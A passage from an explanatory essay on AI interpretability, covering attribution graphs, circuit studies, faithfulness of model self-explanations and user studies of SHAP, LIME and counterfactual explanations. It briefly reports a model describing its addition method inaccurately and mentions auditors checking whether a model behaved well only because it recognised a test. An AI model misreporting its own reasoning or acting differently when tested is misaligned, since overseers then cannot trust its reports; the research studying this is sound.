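Ameisen and colleagues first train a *replacement model*, a more readable substitute for the language model. Inside a language model, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and other layers use many neurons to process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The replacement model instead uses artificial neurons called *features*, which imitate the output of these processing layers. The training penalises having many features active at once, which encourages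 each to specialise. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical position. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

The imitation is imperfect. For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next fragment as the original on only half of the test prompts (texts for the model to continue), although the test left out the easiest ones. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by adding unexplained "error" terms for whatever the features missed and copying the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but only for that prompt.

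The next step is to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of what influenced what. Its points are the active features, the fragments of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

activity of the first feature × weight of the connection between them,

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps the most influential parts. It typically removes nine in ten of the points and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

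Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence or identified the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

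The graph describes the stand-in, so the last step is to intervene in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

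This is good evidence for the two-step route, because random damage would probably not produce the capital of the intended state. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. However, some of their interventions pushed features far beyond their normal activity. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually tried an intervention at several depths in the model and used the depth with the largest effect.

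Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can miss the interesting part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

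Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. This is partly because the corrected replacement is a local approximation. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to one that matches a curve at one point and diverges from it further away. A gradient explanation works the same way.

### Sums and capitals

Addition is the easiest place to look for a general mechanism, because there are few enough questions to cover the whole range. For 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues then recorded which features were active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The connections among those features mostly followed the same pattern, so the graph for 36 + 59 was an instance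 of a general mechanism.

The researchers had, however, covered every question in the range, like an outsider who asks the first lender about all 16 kinds of applicant. When they had looked only at examples from ordinary text, they wrongly thought the "6 + 9" feature was for any sum ending in 5. The general account also led to a wrong prediction. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

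The "6 + 9" feature is also active outside explicit arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This supports the hopeful view that one well-understood graph can reveal a part that the model uses in many contexts. But features can be much narrower than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve.

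Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) later tested the Dallas mechanism on a larger scale in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They made graphs for 100 questions of the same form, half about US states and half about countries, using Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Another language model grouped the features, for about five cents a graph, and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing that group generally made the correct answer less probable, and amplifying it made the answer more probable.

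The explanation of one example therefore also fit nearly all closely similar examples, even in a different model. But Patel and colleagues knew which step to look for. They also ran their method on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, with no particular mechanism in mind. A language model picked the ten most promising graphs, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model had written anything about water, which suggests that it was already preparing the phrase "Fork of the Flathead River".

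### Measuring what prompts have in common

Other researchers compare *circuits*, the parts of a model that appear responsible for a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and found a circuit for every prompt in five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of parts with the highest estimated influence on the answer. A task's general circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of its individual circuits.

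When the parts were large blocks of the model, the general circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each individual circuit. However, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The model seems to need the same blocks for almost everything, so the high coverage may not indicate a mechanism specific to each task. When the parts were single neurons, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the general circuit covered only about 4% of each individual circuit.

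A sceptic could conclude that identifying large parts explains too little about a task, while identifying small ones explains too little about how the model handles other prompts. More encouragingly, the few recurring neurons mattered, since disabling them did more damage than disabling the same number of random ones. The circuits found also depend on the method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Block-level circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those found by one of the methods for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

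A general circuit should also work on new prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by varying the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks. They used 600 prompts of one variant to find a circuit, then tried it on 200 prompts of another. Their measure, *faithfulness*, is roughly the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the circuit works normally.

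Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. A circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, so someone who had studied only the first kind would have explained 600 prompts well but the task as a whole poorly.

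Most pairs transferred in at least one direction, so the variants usually had something in common. Overlap was a weak indicator of how much they had in common. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

Rai and colleagues also found that what looks like one mechanism in a circuit can be two. A circuit found from a mixture of addition and box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the separate circuit for each task did not work on the other task's questions. Averaging over prompts can therefore mislead, just as averaging SHAP values can. To avoid this, they sort the prompts into groups with similar patterns of influence before looking for a circuit in each group.

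In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether overlap could predict success on individual questions. They gave 13 models 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in words. For each model, they found the 1% of neurons that contributed most to its answers in each format.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
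|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

Within a model, too, answers that relied more on the digit circuit were more often correct, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English. Answers that barely used the circuit were almost always wrong, but using it strongly did not guarantee a correct answer.

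This measurement predicts whether the model is right on a single problem, without anyone needing to know the correct answer. Because it uses the answer the model has already given, it can help someone decide whether to trust that answer but can't forecast it. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two, a simpler measure, how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next fragments, did about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

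### Asking the model

Language models can also explain their answers in words, which takes much less work than tracing a circuit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, but had learned to add in a different way.

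Still, someone who believed the false account would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums. An explanation can therefore be right about the behaviour even when it is wrong about the mechanism. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures only how much an explanation helps a reader predict the system's answer to a changed question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a foolish policy, but if the statement were true, people could use it to predict exactly when the model would refuse.

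Readers can often guess the new answer without the explanation, so a fair test has them predict it twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out such a test. Readers first predict from the original question, its answer and the changed question, then predict again after seeing the explanation as well. For the sums, anyone who can add would do equally well both times, so the test would give the explanation no credit.

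Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes/no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. The changed question came from real data and differed in at most two facts. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. The score was

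(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

so a rise from 75% to 80% would count as 20%, because it removes a fifth of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, the readers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

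In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

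Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent but small. An outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what readers learned could have come from any sensible discussion of the case. The changed questions were also close to the originals, so the results show that one explanation helps a little with a similar case, but not how many explanations someone would need to predict a model in general.

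Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested stranger behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*, with less encouraging results. They had an AI system search models' responses for anything unexpected and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

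The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which edits would change a behaviour. It was given the conversation and, in some runs, one of three tools that describe what is active inside the model. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, and suggest that tools with access to a model's weights or circuits might do better.

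They also trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on types of prompt that were not in the training data, and ended up predicting about as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the conversation as an outside observer. Training them to write free explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

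Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. They trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. This suggests that an outsider can learn as much from records of how a model responds to edits as the model itself can. The result doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared written explanations from models without such training.

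Anyone who can run a model can change the question and see how the model responds, without needing an explanation. Explanations matter most when that is impossible, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their negative result as a warning about such cases, where nobody can check the tools' output.

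## What people learn from several explained cases

The theorems about recovering a rule give a number of explained cases that is enough for an observer who draws every valid conclusion from them. People miss many of those conclusions and draw others that do not follow. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) measured how much people learn from SHAP values and how much they think they have learned.

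In the study, 40 volunteers supervised by video and 107 online workers were asked to imagine they were private lenders. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and coloured each fact about the borrower red or blue according to its SHAP value. Participants could load new sets of 16 requests and test invented borrowers. The model, a random forest, used seven facts about each borrower, which allow 384 combinations.

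Participants then answered eight questions. In six, they chose which of five ranges the model's estimate for a borrower would fall into, and in two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

At each stage, participants also rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

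| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Taking the test did not lower participants' confidence much, but seeing the results did. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

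Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history determined the prediction regardless of the other facts, then loaded more cases and found an exception. All six noticed that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some found it hard to tell whether an odd case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern.

The test was demanding, and participants' answers were on average only a little over one range from the correct range. Chromik and colleagues also didn't test anyone who had seen only the predictions, so we can't tell how much of the small improvement over guessing came from the SHAP values.

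### Four uses and their tests

Someone who predicts badly may still have learned enough for another purpose. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) notes that there is no standard measure of how well end users understand explanations. A single measure would be hard to devise because people use explanations for at least four purposes, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The table gives a test for each use. Its last column shows the smallest number of explained cases that could be enough for the first lender, which approves people who have a guarantor or who have both high income and low debt.

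| Use | Test | Fewest explained cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new outcomes | Does she predict unseen cases better than someone without explanations? | Four, one for each sufficient reason |
| Noticing that a feature matters | Can she tell whether changing it ever changes an outcome? | One to show that it does, four to show that it never does |
| Contesting a decision | Does her evidence oblige the lender to review or reverse it? | One, her own, with proof that the file is wrong |
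| Repairing the system | Can she find the fault, and does the correction remove it? | One that shows the fault, and four to check the corrected rule |

These are minimum numbers for a very simple rule, and they assume that she sees the right cases and makes no mistakes.

### Predicting new outcomes

When people predict badly, either the explanations lack the necessary information or the people can't extract it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, try to tell which by training algorithms to do the participants' task. Each algorithm receives the same material people see, learns from examples with the correct answers, and then answers new questions. If it succeeds where people fail, the material contained the necessary information.

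For predictions, they compared their algorithm with people in an earlier experiment. The people were right 71% of the time without explanations, 76% with anchors and 82% with LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around one case. After only 16 examples, the algorithm reached 82%, 89% and 94% in the same three conditions. The explanations ranked in the same order for both, and each seems to have helped the algorithm more than it helped the people.

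However, the algorithm also received an explanation of each case whose outcome it had to predict. Its score therefore partly measures how much an explanation reveals about the case it explains. A rejected applicant who wants to predict what will happen to her neighbour has no explanation of the neighbour's case.

The choice of cases can matter more than the explanations attached to them. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, using programs that had learned to play Pacman. One had trained on the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost points whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants watched short clips of each program, built around five moments in its play.

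Some participants saw clips of random moments, and others saw clips of moments that an algorithm had picked. The algorithm picked moments when the program predicted very different results for its possible moves, and it skipped any moment too similar to one already chosen. Half of each group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced a move. The clips show how the program behaves in general, while the maps explain single moves.

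Participants who saw the selected moments were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each program. Among participants without the maps, those who saw the selected moments were also better at choosing which of two programs should play for them. The maps made no significant difference to either task, although people who had both the selected moments and the maps tended to write better descriptions of the programs' strategies. Huber and colleagues report that most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers. Although the number of moments was fixed at five, people's understanding depended heavily on which five they saw.

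### Noticing that a feature matters

A person may need only one explanation to notice that a feature matters, but it has to be the right kind. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased, and gave one explained case with each question. After four practice examples, an algorithm answered correctly 93% of the time with LIME and 56% with SHAP values. Even 1,000 practice examples raised the SHAP score only to 65%. People also did better with LIME (69%) than with SHAP values (41%), where guessing would give 50%.

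SHAP values mislead here, as the second lender's refused applicant shows. Her income contributed −2 to her score compared with a wealthier group. Someone could easily conclude that a higher income would hurt her, but the −2 means only that she earns less than people in that group.

What people notice can also depend on whether the explanation is about the rule or the case. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 people a model's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The model used race, age, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. Each person rated the fairness of the predictions for six defendants on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race alone would have reversed the prediction.

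Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation. The two rule-level explanations were a list showing how strongly each feature counted and a summary of how often people with each feature had reoffended. The two case-level explanations were a list of the changes that would have reversed the individual prediction and the share of otherwise identical people in the records who had the predicted outcome.

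People rated the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with case-level explanations than with rule-level ones. The clearest difference was between the list of changes that would reverse the prediction, which could mention race explicitly, and the list of feature strengths. Most of the other comparisons between case-level and rule-level explanations were borderline or not significant. The records of identical people may also have lowered ratings for a reason unrelated to race. Some participants objected that the evidence was thin, because only a little over half of those people had reoffended.

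About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor to use, and they did not react badly to learning that it had decided a case. A fairness rating therefore depends on both what people notice and what they object to. Rule-level explanations also made predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning, whether or not that trust was deserved.

Dodge and colleagues made sure that each of these participants saw two of the important cases, so nobody had to find them. Race was decisive in only 23 of the 1,015 cases in the data they drew on, so someone reading explanations of random cases would need to read about 130 for a 95% chance of seeing one in which race was decisive. The list of feature strengths immediately shows that the model uses race, but not whose prediction depended on it.

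### Finding a fault

Some faults do not show up in any single case. Chen and colleagues took an example that 4 of 11 users had mentioned in an earlier study of data scientists. A model uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. In the faulty version of the data, one in ten high earners has their real age replaced with the average age, 38. A single 38-year-old with a high income looks normal, but a model trained on these records will treat being exactly 38 as a sign of high income.

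The algorithm had to decide whether a model had been trained on clean or faulty data, given a set of cases with the model's predictions and, usually, explanations. Chen and colleagues varied the number of cases in each set. They also gave groups of 20 people the same task, but always with 1,000 cases, plotted on charts.

| Explanation | Algorithm, 1 case | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
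|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 63% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

(The additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves can serve as its explanation.)

SHAP values for ten cases contain much of the necessary information, and those for 100 cases contain nearly all of it. LIME was the best explanation for the question about a single feature, but on this task the algorithm was still wrong about a quarter of the time even with 1,000 LIME explanations. So the number of cases someone needs depends on the combination of task and explanation method, and a method that is efficient for one task can be nearly useless for another.

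People given SHAP values for 1,000 cases were right only two-thirds of the time, although the algorithm never failed with the same number of cases. Their difficulty was seeing the pattern. Chen and colleagues also set an easier task than repairing a real model, since participants didn't have to locate the fault, correct the data or check that the new model worked.

The table shows how the algorithm's accuracy grew with the number of cases, but it has only one column for people. Dodge and colleagues always used six cases, and Huber and colleagues always used five moments. Chromik and colleagues let participants load as many sets as they liked, so the most interested participants may have looked at more. To learn how many explained cases people need, researchers would have to randomly assign groups different numbers of cases and keep everything else the same, which none of these experiments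 did. The 2026 test by Mayne and colleagues used language models as readers and gave them one explanation at a time.

### Contesting a decision

An applicant who wants to contest a lender's refusal, as European law allows, needs evidence that the lender got her own case wrong. She does not have to predict anyone else's outcome. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors cannot provide such evidence.

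They judge a lender by its own standards. Suppose it wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. A refusal is then mistaken if more than 90% of people with the applicant's characteristics repay and the model has underestimated their chance of repaying.

Now suppose her counterfactual is an income just £50 higher. She may reasonably feel that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has misjudged one of them, but that could be the other applicant, who should also have been refused. Any system with a cut-off will treat some almost identical people differently, so her principle can't hold for every pair.

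LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan *improves* her chances, the model has probably estimated someone's risk badly. That person may not be her, and the error may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for anchors. In each case, even if the applicant's intuition is correct, the explanation shows at most that the model is wrong about someone like her.

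They propose three other kinds of evidence, including proof that the file is wrong. If the model approves the applicant once the debts in her file are corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Another kind is information the model didn't use, such as a student's early drafts of an essay that software flagged as cheating.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. If 30 would approve her and 70 would refuse, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. This shows that the lender's method is unreliable in her case, but the refusal may still be correct, and the lender could reply that most of the models would also refuse her.

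Huang and Grote (2026) give the best answer to this argument in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, though they were not replying to it. They distinguish having enough evidence to overturn a decision from having enough to trigger a review, and they think contesting a decision requires only the second. On this view, one counterfactual can be enough. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he has good grounds to demand a review, even if an extra year of experience would also have got him the interview.

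Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so the two papers are compatible. An explanation can rarely prove that the lender misjudged someone's chance of repaying, but it can show that the decision depended on something the lender had no right to consider. *The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study of experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, also supports the lower standard. Participants called SHAP values partially suitable for contesting a decision. One comment was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

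Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A company can choose a true but harmless one, such as the extra year of experience. Forbidden features also have to be checked in combination. A woman who is not white might learn that she would not have got an interview as a white woman or as a man who is not white, when she would have got one as a white man. With three such features there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value. An auditor who knows that a model is linear may need just one query, but applicants rarely know that.

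Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is meant to protect the model and other people's private information. Huang and Grote also accept that counterfactuals are a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank recorded a mortgage applicant's debts wrongly, a counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debts, whereas she could check her file. Freiesleben and colleagues want her to have both the file and the chance to run the model on corrected facts, which would itself be a counterfactual, but one she has chosen.

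### How much of a rule people can hold in mind

People learn little from separate cases, so showing them the rule may work better. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results that support this. People who could see how an algorithm worked were much better at generalising than people who had SHAP values or counterfactuals. Those with SHAP values overestimated how well they could generalise. Counterfactuals made people worse at generalising, perhaps because they drew attention to the facts a person could change and away from the rest.

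But a rule has to be short enough to follow. Dodge and colleagues cite one experiment in which people understood a system best when its explanations were both accurate and complete, and another in which people performed worse when explanations were longer and more complex. Psychologists usually estimate that people can think about the interactions between only about four variables at once, or five at most.

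The first lender's rule is within that limit because only three facts matter. A scorecard with 40 facts can also be manageable if each fact adds a fixed number of points, since the reader can deal with them one at a time. A rule is harder to understand when the effect of one fact depends on several others. In Chromik and colleagues' model, the effect of a borrower's credit history could depend on six other facts. A table of all 384 combinations would let anyone look up the model's estimate for any borrower, but few readers could tell from it when credit history matters.

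Grouping facts under a single name can shorten a rule. If the first lender calls the combination of high income and low debt "able to afford the loan", its rule becomes "approve anyone who can afford the loan or has a guarantor", which has two parts instead of three. This works because income and debt affect the decision only through that combination. If the lender also required people with guarantors to have a high income, the shorter rule would wrongly approve those who didn't.
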